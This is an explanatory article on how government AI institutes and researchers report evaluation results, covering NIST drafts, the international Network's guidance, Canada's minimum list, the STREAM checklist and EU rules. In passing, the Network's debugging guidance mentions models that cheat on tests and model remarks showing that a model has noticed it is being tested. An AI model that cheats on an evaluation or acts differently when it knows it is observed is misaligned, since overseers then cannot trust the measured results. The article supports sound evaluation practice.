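# Standardized reporting formats for government AI evaluation results

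## What government evaluation reports are and why their format matters

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI models, chiefly large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. These bodies give a model a set of tasks, measure how often it succeeds and publish some of the results. An evaluation report describes such a test and its results. A reporting format is a fixed list of what the report must contain, either as a template that a person fills in or as a schema, a structure that software can read and check.

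The list matters because a score is hard to interpret on its own. If an institute announces that a model solved 65% of a set of hacking tasks, the reader doesn't know which version of the model it tested, what tools the model had, how many attempts it got, or who decided what counted as solved. Consistent practices on these points are "only beginning to emerge", according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026.

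### The institutes and their Network

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release, briefs policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. AI companies give it access to unreleased models. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government first named it the AI Safety Institute and promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that it would "make its work available to the world".

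Its US counterpart, which is part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", and the new name is in line with that order. The institute published its assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai under the name CAISI. Its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security (especially cyber, biological and chemical ones), and assessments of both American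 and adversary systems.

Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US as chair. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, the members agreed on four areas of work. Two relate directly to reports: best practices for testing models, and common approaches to interpreting the tests.

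The group adopted its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name reflects the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, emphasized the removal of "safety", which the UK and US institutes had each dropped from their own names earlier that year. Both readings can be right. Either way, a group whose stated business is measurement fairly clearly has more reason to care how its members record measurements than a group whose business is safety policy.

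Agreement is not certain, though, because the members want different things from the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the US aim as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". According to its web page, CAISI must also ensure US dominance of international standards. That goal is in tension with a format that ten governments would own jointly.

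### From a set of tasks to a published number

An evaluation is a set of tasks that an institute gives to a model under a stated procedure, with a rule for scoring the outputs. Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model can break into software. It collects 50 small programs, each of which has one security flaw and contains a secret code that can be read only by exploiting that flaw. Each program is a *test item*, and the model solves it by submitting the code.

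A language model only produces text, so the institute wraps it in software called a *scaffold*, which passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and selects what to keep in view once the record grows too long for the model to take in at once. A model that acts over many steps through a scaffold is an agent. The institute also has to choose *inference settings*, which affect how the model produces its output. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next piece of text. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through before it acts, and a token limit caps the total amount of text, measured in word fragments called tokens. If the institute raises the limit tenfold, a model that ran out of room on the harder programs may well solve a few more.

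The model gets four tries at each program because its output varies between attempts. Each try is a *trial*, so 50 items yield 200 trials. The *transcript* is the full log of a trial, including everything the model received and wrote and every command it ran.

Before the run it reports, the institute usually does some tuning. For example, the model might at first misread the instructions and submit a file name instead of the code, which a clearer prompt would fix. Adjusting prompts, settings and scaffold so that the model shows the capability under test is called *elicitation*. The Network's guidance for evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that too little elicitation makes the score understate what the model can do. It also warns of overfitting, where the institute tunes so closely to its 50 programs that the score no longer carries over to others.

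A score also depends on whether the model was tested with its *safeguards* on. These are the developer's measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block them. The model in the example might decline to attack any of the programs and score zero with safeguards on, while its score with them off would show what it could do for someone who had got past them. Both scores are valid, but a reader can't use either without knowing which condition it came from.

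The *grader* determines whether each trial succeeded. Here it is a short program that compares the code the model submitted with the correct one. If the task had been to write an explanation of the flaw, the institute would have needed a person or a second model, called an LLM judge, to grade it.

Suppose 130 of the 200 trials succeeded, a rate of 65%, and the model solved 41 of the 50 programs at least once (82%) and 22 of them on all four tries (44%). All three figures come from the same transcripts, and an author could call any of them "the success rate". NIST observes that evaluators often report a single accuracy figure, the proportion of correct outputs, which can describe either how the model does on these particular items or how it would do on the larger population of items like them. A careful report adds a *confidence interval*, a range around the score that reflects how far it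 could vary by chance under stated assumptions.

How a report counts interrupted runs can change its results. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers three OpenAI models' performance on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. UK AISI's headline, that both models succeeded in every completed run, is accurate, but counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's result from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12, or 92%. Excluding the run seems fairer here because the fault had nothing to do with the model. As a general rule,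 though, excluding interrupted runs would flatter any model whose failures tend to show up as crashes, so a report should give both counts.

Time and cost figures have the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours and $168. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, published within days of it by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably for the model's quickest run. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of about three.

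### What institutes produce

The public report on one model, or on a few named models, is the most familiar kind of output. The Zero Energy paper is one, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, is another. Institutes also produce four other kinds:

- Trend reports pool many tests to show how capabilities change. UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of the institute's testing. A narrower comparison on AISI's home page puts recent open-weight models level, on cyber tasks, with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, against a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
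- Joint test reports come from two or more institutes that examine the same model. The US and UK institutes have done this before a model's release, and the Network has run exercises of its own.
- Private reports go to a developer or a ministry. Outsiders see little of them, but UK AISI says that its early access to models lets it support companies' safety decisions, and TRT Haber reported that the Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before publication.
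- Contributions to a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks, put an institute's findings before the public inside somebody else's format, often as a paragraph or two.

One test can appear in several of these. Zero Energy led to a technical paper, a blog post, advance notice to the Prime Minister and a companion post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security. If a figure appears without its test conditions at one step, they are hard to restore at the next.

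### Who reads the reports

Ministers and their officials want to know whether something has changed that calls for action, and how sure the institute is. They may act quickly. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences, and TRT Haber reported its view that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. His caution was justified because, according to Help Net Security, UK AISI ran the models with safeguards disabled against a network that had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. Policymakers need such conditions stated in plain words next to the headline result. The Network's members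 agree in principle. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports their view that non-specialists should be able to follow a report's key elements.

Buyers, meaning firms and public bodies choosing a model, will use it as the developer ships it, with safeguards on and a limited budget, so a best-case score after weeks of elicitation may mislead them. They also need to know how often the model makes each kind of error, which a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show. The Network's guidance gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where one employer may want above all to avoid missing strong candidates and another to avoid letting weak ones through.

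A developer wants to know exactly which version the institute tested and where it succeeded or failed, ideally with transcripts. OpenAI's response to the Zero Energy report focused on the version tested. According to TRT Haber, the company said that UK AISI had examined a pre-release version and that the public model had stricter safeguards. Other institutes want the most detail because they may want to rerun the test, which requires the items, the scaffold, the settings and the grading rule.

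These demands conflict, since a minister has time for one page and another institute would read two hundred. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from France's institute, INESIA, to start by settling what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. That helps an institute plan a test, but published reports also reach people they weren't written for. Mathur's article, for example, describes Zero Energy as the simulation of an attack on "a small, weakly defended company network", with stronger controls. The phrase comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), where it describes an older and easier range called The Last Ones. A standard box at the top of the report, naming the range and its defences, might have prevented the mix-up.

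### Format, method and benchmark

A benchmark is a reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US institute and released in late 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't train on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls it "essentially a standardized test". Scale tested about 30 models, which generally had an accuracy of around 50%, and the best reached 67%.

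An evaluation method, or protocol, is the procedure for using such a set. The Network's guidance includes in it the choice of items, the format of prompts, and how the evaluator queries the model and scores its outputs. A reporting format covers only what the evaluator writes down about the evaluation. Two institutes could test the same model on DualChem by the same method and still publish reports that nobody can compare, if one gives the number of trials and the state of the safeguards and the other gives only a score of 67%. Two institutes that fill in the same template but use different scaffolds will get scores that don't match, but the template will at least let a reader see a likely reason. No format can fix a poor test. If the 600 questions failed to capture what makes chemical knowledge dangerous, a complete template would accurately record a test that didn't measure that danger.

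How detailed the record has to be is partly an empirical question, and the Network's first joint test provided some evidence. Technical experts from the US, UK and Singapore institutes led the test in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that even small differences in method can affect the results.

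## What governments have agreed on reporting

Governments haven't agreed on a format for evaluation reports. The Network's ten members share some principles, including that evaluators should disclose their methods and that templates help them do so. But in February 2026 they reported no consensus on how flexible a template should be, and the guidance they completed that July has neither a template nor a section on reporting. The nearest to an official template is an American draft for documenting AI models, in which evaluation results are optional.

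Almost all of this material is voluntary. EU law requires the companies that develop models to report, but it doesn't specify what an institute should put in its own reports.

### Agreement on principles

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI had prepared from its experience of testing models with American AI companies. The draft covers tests that software grades, often with an LLM judge, and is mainly for the technical staff who run them. It describes how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

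NIST's draft practices are voluntary and have no legal force. NIST described them as preliminary and asked commenters which ones evaluators already follow and which are still emerging. The Network cited the text as an initial public draft in July, and there is no sign of a final version since.

The three practices in the reporting stage cover uncertainty, sharing the details of the evaluation, and what NIST calls qualified claims. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI recommends reporting uncertainty as confidence intervals or standard errors. (A standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance.) The institute in the earlier hacking example would therefore publish a range along with its 65%. NIST covers the statistics in a companion document, AI 800-3.

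Sharing the details lets a reader see how a score was produced. In the hacking example, those details would be the model version, scaffold, settings and scoring rule.

A qualified claim goes no further than the test supports. For example, a report could say "The model succeeded in 65% of trials on these 50 programs, with safeguards off", but that result wouldn't support the claim "The model can break into most software", because the programs were small and each had a flaw the institute knew about. ExecutiveGov's summary includes a warning against this kind of overgeneralising.

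The Box Commons pointed out in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results are increasingly used for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. It asked NIST to consider the non-specialists who rely on these results, since the practice on qualified claims addresses technical readers. The complaint is fair, because an insurer is less likely than an engineer to notice that a claim covers only 50 small programs and so needs the limits spelled out more fully.

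*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, presents findings on the reliability of agents, roughly whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. In the hacking example, the model solved 82% of the programs at least once but only 44% on every try, which shows why a report should cover reliability.

Two weeks after the draft appeared, the Network published a list of principles that its members had discussed in San Diego the previous December. NIST called the consensus preliminary and said that it reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. Like the draft, the list is not binding. AISI published it as a blog post summarising discussions, and no institute committed in it to changing its reports.

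The members agreed that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it and refer to that purpose in the report. Evaluators should also communicate their methods, choices and reasons so that others can replicate the results. If they use the results to support claims about the real world, they should state their justifications and uncertainties explicitly.

Another principle is that a report should describe each evaluation separately, including how evaluators elicited the model's capabilities. Suppose an institute spent three weeks tuning a model's prompts for hacking tasks and one afternoon tuning them for biology questions. If the report pooled the two under "dangerous capabilities", readers couldn't tell that the biology score is more likely to understate what the model can do.

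These principles are broad enough that two institutes could follow them and still publish reports that don't match. One might describe its scaffold in a sentence and the other in a ten-page appendix, and each could claim to have communicated its methods. A template would reduce this mismatch, and the members agreed that templates are an effective way to support transparency. They couldn't agree on how much a template should specify in advance, because evaluators may need to run many kinds of tests.

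One template is hard to fit to different kinds of evaluation. An attack on a simulated network needs a scaffold, a time limit and an account of the network's defences, while a set of chemistry questions such as DualChem needs none of these. A template with a field for each would leave the chemistry evaluator with many blanks, and one short enough to suit both tests would omit much of what matters about the attack.

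### Reporting duties in the Network's guidance

The UK, as coordinator, promised to expand the principles into a more detailed document, which the members completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI describes it as the Network's first best practice guidance and expects agreement between institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the model's developer. These could include the institutes themselves, but none of them commits in the document to following it.

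The guidance covers objectives, procedure design, elicitation, running the test and, finally, debugging. It has no equivalent of the reporting stage in NIST's draft, and the Network explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. The table below collects the instructions relevant to reports, which appear throughout these sections, usually a sentence at a time. The middle column lists what the Network tells evaluators to *report*, and the right-hand column lists what it tells them to document, record or keep.

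| Part of the evaluation | Report | Document, record or keep |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and choice of benchmark | The purpose of the evaluation | What each benchmark claims to measure, how accurate that claim is and how it relates to the purpose |
| Elicitation | | Each change to prompts, settings or scoring, with the reason and the effect; settings tried and dropped; how the evaluator split the items between tuning and the final test |
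| Model and inference settings | Reasoning effort | Model version; temperature and similar settings; the company serving the model; whether safeguards were on; any attempts to bypass them |
| Scoring | Uncertainty, for example as standard errors or confidence intervals | Number of trials per item; the metric; how several trials on one item become one score |
| Running the test | | Full logs of the model and of any LLM judge; the exact version of the code; the purpose of each run |
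| Debugging | Remarks by the model that show it has noticed the test, and their possible effect on validity | Problems found and what the evaluator did about them |

The middle column has only four items. The Network doesn't settle whether the records in the right-hand column belong in the published report or in the evaluator's own files. On a literal reading, an evaluator would have to publish the reasoning effort but could leave out which version of the model it tested.

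The members surely didn't intend that. In February they had agreed that a report should allow others to replicate the results, which nobody can do without knowing the version. The guidance also gives transparency as the reason for documenting elicitation, so that others can judge whether the test was fair, which they can do only if they see the documentation. But an evaluator that is short of time, or under pressure from a developer, could keep most of the right-hand column private without violating the wording.

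The instructions are also poorly placed. The one on uncertainty, arguably the most important for anyone reading a score, is in a list of common problems under debugging, next to advice on models that cheat, so an evaluator looking for guidance on writing up results could easily miss it. In the section on objectives, the Network asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, acknowledge what they left out and discuss the benchmark's limitations. These would make a good opening page for a report, though the Network doesn't present them that way.

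When evaluators compare models, the Network wants them to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. It allows prompts and inference settings to differ, because a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about what that model can do. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Because the settings may differ, readers need a list of them to interpret the comparison, but reasoning effort is the only setting that the Network explicitly tells evaluators to report.

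The closest thing to a reporting procedure is the Network's glossary definition of *preregistration*, which involves writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report of the results before starting work with the model. The Network calls this best practice but never mentions it in the main text. A draft report with blanks for the numbers would in effect be a template, though each evaluator would write its own.

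The Network's guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do a task, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of agents. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but for questions specific to agents, such as how to design the scaffold, the Network refers evaluators to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2 and a protocol by METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI agents.

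The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, so it excludes UK AISI's Zero Energy test and would exclude many of the results most likely to make a government act. AISI said after the Seoul meeting that the members would next work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents. Until that work appears, there is no agreed international advice on how to describe the scaffold in reports of agent tests, where that description is most needed.

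The Network also says it is an open question which of its recommendations an evaluator should keep if it lacks the resources to follow them all. A short list of essential recommendations would answer part of that question.

### Canada's minimum list

The Canadian AI Safety Institute offered such a list in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post on the website of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department. The post belongs to a series in which Network members took up the open questions from February. It applies to evaluations of every kind, by developers, outside firms, government agencies and academics. At minimum, it proposes, evaluators should state:

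- what the evaluation is for and which contexts of use it applies to
- what it measures, and how
- which model or system they tested, and its settings
- the caveats and limits on how to interpret the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest

Most of this resembles the February principles, but ISED details what belongs under each heading. If an LLM judge graded the outputs, the report should give the judge's prompt and model version and state to what extent people checked its decisions. If people graded them, it should give the instructions they received. It should also state whether the test set is public, what tasks and languages it contains, and when it was written, because answers go out of date. ISED's example is the question of who the current Prime Minister of Canada is. A model could get this wrong by giving an answer that was right when its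 training data ended.

For the model, ISED wants the version, the temperature and the text the model received as context, including any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's own text). This is meant to let others repeat the evaluation or judge how far it applies to their own use.

ISED also wants a confidence interval in almost every report. In its example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly looks better on scores alone, but the two intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to rank it above the first.

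The item on conflicts of interest is new; neither the February principles nor the July guidance mentions them. Government institutes have interests of their own. They depend on companies for early access to models, and may worry about losing it if they publish a harsh report. CAISI also assesses Chinese models while it has the task of ensuring US dominance in standards. None of this shows that any result is wrong, but ISED wants conflicts of interest disclosed so that readers can decide how much independent confirmation to ask for.

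The post has no more legal force than the Network's own documents. It sets out one institute's proposals and does not commit Canada or any other member to following them. ISED also says that evaluators should disclose information in proportion to the system's potential impact and risk, and that they may withhold details that would help an attacker or spoil the test.

ISED expects evaluators to use templates more and more. It argues that greater alignment makes results easier to compare, but warns that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It doesn't explain how the gaming would work. Perhaps a developer that knew which figures every report would contain could tune its models to those figures. That is a good reason to vary the tests but a weaker reason to vary the form, since a fixed field for the model version or for whether safeguards were on gives developers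 nothing to game. Flexibility makes more sense for fields such as time limits and running costs, which don't apply to every test.

In a blog post, Canada's ISED links to a CAISI template as an example. The template isn't yet working as a shared format, because evaluators know it mainly through that link. ISED doesn't list its fields, neither the Network's July guidance nor NIST's notice on AI 800-2 mentions it, and it is hard to find elsewhere. It might have been a natural starting point for a common format, since the US founded the Network and another member now recommends it.

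### An American template on its way to ISO

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), sets out its fields in full. NIST published it in July 2026 as AI 300-1. It provides forms for describing datasets and models to the public. The forms mainly suit developers describing their own products, so evaluation is only one of the eight fields for a model. The others are identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, maintenance and governance.

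Only the identifying descriptors are required, and they must let a reader tell whether a given model is the one in the document. Governance is recommended, and the other six fields, including evaluation, are optional. A developer could therefore publish nothing about its tests and still claim that its documentation conforms. If it does include information about evaluation, the evaluation field must contain or point to that information, so readers know where to look.

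An annex to the draft has a stricter version, the default profile, which raises evaluation to "recommended" and divides it into subfields:

| Subfield | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Methods of measurement, and whether software, people or both carried them out | Recommended |
| Evaluation datasets | Documentation of each dataset, or its main characteristics if it is secret | Recommended |
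| Third-party evaluation | Who tested the model, what they covered and what access they had | Optional |
| Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Performance overall and broken down, possibly with a link to an outside report | Optional |
| Performance limitations | Limits that the tests revealed | Recommended if users might not notice them |
| Metrics and results | The metrics and the model's scores, particularly on established benchmarks | Recommended |
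| Robustness | Performance under changed or hostile conditions | Optional |
| Reliability of the evaluation | How stable and reproducible the results are, possibly with confidence intervals | Optional |
| Risk and impact analyses | Known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts | Recommended if the public record links this or a similar model to harm |

A document can leave all of these fields empty and still conform to the default profile, because they are only recommended. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost every report, but here they are one possible entry in an optional subfield.

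If the hacking example were reported on this form, the 50 programs would go under datasets and the code that checks the model's answers under methodology. The 65% would go under metrics and results, and its confidence interval under reliability. The institute's name and the access it had would go under third-party evaluation, and the state of the safeguards probably would too. The form has no field for the number of trials, the elicitation or the scaffold.

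Amironesei and Dunietz left out the scaffold. They define a model as its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they exclude whole AI systems, which include the components around a model, because ways of documenting whole systems are less mature. NIST also found no principled basis for including some components and excluding others, and asked reviewers for suggestions.

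The document covers the model but not the system around it, which is awkward for reporting safeguards. A developer that trained its model to refuse harmful requests can report this in the training field, but a separate program that screens the model's outputs is part of the system and falls outside the document.

Leaving out the scaffold is reasonable in a standard that describes models, but it would be a serious gap in a format for reporting tests of agents, where the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. An evaluator could still describe the scaffold under methodology, or in an added field, which the draft allows. However, two evaluators would quite likely put the description in different places, and software that searched their reports might find only one of the descriptions.

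The draft lets anyone write a profile, an extension that adds fields or makes optional ones mandatory, as long as it doesn't contradict the basic template. The Network could write a profile for institutes that makes the evaluation fields mandatory and adds fields for the scaffold, elicitation and trials, with further profiles for chemistry questions or simulated attacks. This would partly address ISED's worry about rigidity, because every report would share a small core and the rest could vary. The form wouldn't fit perfectly, since it is designed to describe a model and institutes want to describe a test. The Network's guidance, published the same month as the draft, doesn't mention AI 300-1.

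NIST doesn't intend to own the result. AI 300-1 is a *zero draft*, a text that NIST writes with public input and then hands to the private bodies that make standards. It has several stages to go through:

1. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and then plans to publish a final version.
2. NIST will submit that version to INCITS/AI, the committee, led by the private sector, that represents the US in international work on AI standards.
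3. INCITS/AI must choose to propose it to SC 42, the subcommittee for AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).
4. SC 42 must accept the proposal as a new project.
5. The project then goes through the usual process of reaching consensus, in which NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

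INCITS/AI could decline to propose the draft, SC 42 could reject it, or the fields could change as SC 42's members work towards consensus. Any resulting standard would be voluntary. The draft uses "shall" throughout, but only to mark what a document must contain for its author to claim conformance. A certification scheme could also require the recommended fields.

NIST is working on two related projects about designing tests. In 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on testing and evaluation, which it wants to fit with ISO and IEC standards on the subject. In August 2026 it released a draft of NIST AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV means test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.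 If many organisations do so, readers will have fewer shared benchmarks, which makes a common way of reporting more valuable.

### What EU law asks of developers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them. The companies must also document their evaluation strategy, results, criteria, metrics, and method for identifying limitations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives them a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

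Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the EU market. The report describes the model and explains how the company assessed and reduced the risks and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The Code also sets a standard for the tests. As the Network notes in its guidance, an appendix to the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result shouldn't come from a flaw in the test, should hold in conditions outside the test, and should be the same when someone repeats the test. The Network recommends much of this to evaluators too, but only as voluntary best practice.

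These duties fall on developers, so the Code doesn't require an institute that tests the same model to report the version, settings or uncertainty. The developer's report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. A reader who wants to compare the two sets of findings may therefore have an institute report that follows no agreed format and a developer report that isn't fully public.

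## Templates and data schemas proposed by researchers

Researchers outside government have gone further than the institutes in specifying what an evaluation report should contain. Since 2025 they have published several templates and a data schema with a large public collection of results. Most would need some adjustment before an institute could use them, and no institute appears to have published a report in any of these formats.

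### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

The most detailed template is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed mainly for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. The first version, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help somebody misuse chemical or biological agents. They chose this field first partly because experts seem to agree more about which capabilities should cause alarm in it than in most other fields.

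The team came from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by a colleague, then merged their drafts. They asked 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people also used a near-final draft to score two real reports, and the team clarified wording that had confused them.

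The result is 28 criteria in six categories. No test has to meet all of them, since some apply only if people did the grading and others only if a model did.

| Category | What the report must state | Fit with an institute's report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability measured and the threat it relates to; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example question with an answer | Good, with sensitive parts of the example blacked out |
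| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of items; answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it; who or what graded, by what process, and how far graders agreed | Good |
| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version; safeguards in force; elicitation techniques | Good, if the developer supplies some of the facts |
| Performance (3) | Representative scores such as the mean and maximum; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions | Good |
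| Baselines (5) | How people did on the same test, who they were and how the evaluator got their best effort, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it | Good, but recruiting experts costs money |
| Interpretation (5) | Overall conclusions; what evidence would overturn them; expected performance of models in the near future; time allowed to study the results before release; notable disagreements | Partial, because the developer controls the release |

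For each criterion, a report gets one point for meeting the full-credit requirement, half a point for meeting only the minimum and zero for anything less. The paper includes a three-page template for writing reports and a rubric for scoring them.

Take the criterion on the number of items. Suppose an institute has a private set of 600 chemistry questions and runs a model on 150 of them. These are three sentences it might publish:

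- "We tested the model on 150 of our 600 questions, which we drew at random" earns the full point.
- "We tested the model on 150 questions" earns half a point, because the reader doesn't know that the institute left out 450 or how it chose the rest.
- "We tested the model on a set of difficult chemistry questions" earns nothing.

The difference matters because an institute that picked the 150 hardest questions would make the model look weaker than one that picked at random.

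To make their criteria hard to satisfy with empty phrases, McCaslin and colleagues avoided broad prompts such as "does it describe how the test was developed?" and chose narrower ones, such as whether the report gives the question-writers' experience in the subject. This partly addresses the concern in ISED's post that rigid templates encourage gaming. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a company can still game the test itself. They score only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can get full marks if it lets the reader see the flaws.

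An institute could use most of STREAM as it stands, but three of its rules would cause trouble.

Only information in the report itself counts toward the criteria. An institute whose findings appear as a paragraph or two in a developer's system card would fail nearly every criterion, however good its own technical paper was. That seems right, because readers of the system card don't have the information.

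For full credit, a report must also estimate how much the tested version differs in capability from the one the developer released. This would have been useful in the Zero Energy case, where OpenAI pointed out afterwards that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. An institute that publishes before the release can't know the final version, and one that publishes later may need the developer's help with the estimate. McCaslin and colleagues accept a short description in words, and suggest that when a company hires an outside evaluator, each side should fill in the fields it knows best. An institute and a developer could divide the work in the same way.

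The rule on withholding dangerous details is harder to adapt. A company may leave them out if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement. When the institute writes the report, another party has to fill this role. A second institute is the obvious candidate, and the Network could arrange it, though McCaslin and colleagues don't discuss the case.

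STREAM also leaves out most of what institutes publish. It doesn't cover cyber ranges, tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task, though the paper has preliminary guidance on the last of these. McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and to AI systems that improve themselves, but no such extension seems to have appeared.

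The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit organisation, described a working group on biological evaluations that will contribute to voluntary guidance and reporting conventions for use in several jurisdictions. The group will cover both specialised biological models and general-purpose ones, with a focus on deliberate misuse. It will not test or certify individual models.

### How company reports score on STREAM

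Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate STREAM, so the scores show how companies reported without it. The sample favors more open companies, because the researchers excluded those that had published too little to compare.

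The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. The best result was 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The level of detail also varied within the o3 report, which met only 8 of 22 criteria for a different test.

The companies often left out different information. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in laboratory work. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the human scores but no intervals.

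Results from the same test show how an unexplained change of format can hide progress. OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is harder. When it tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling, so they did not reflect o3's improvement. OpenAI was hardly concealing the change, since it stated that it had used the single-answer format and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. Still, a sentence on what the easier format might miss would have helped.

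No report included an example question, a complete account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would drop its conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" only by its general subject. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning. STREAM's example of good practice gives readers much more detail while revealing very little that would help an attacker. It shows a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the trait to be enhanced blacked out, along with a heavily redacted answer and a note that the question is about average in difficulty.

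All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they say that applying it took some subjective judgement even with the rubric. To limit this, two of them scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies could object to the results. Even so, a difference of one or two criteria between reports' scores doesn't mean much.

### Every Eval Ever, a record that software can read

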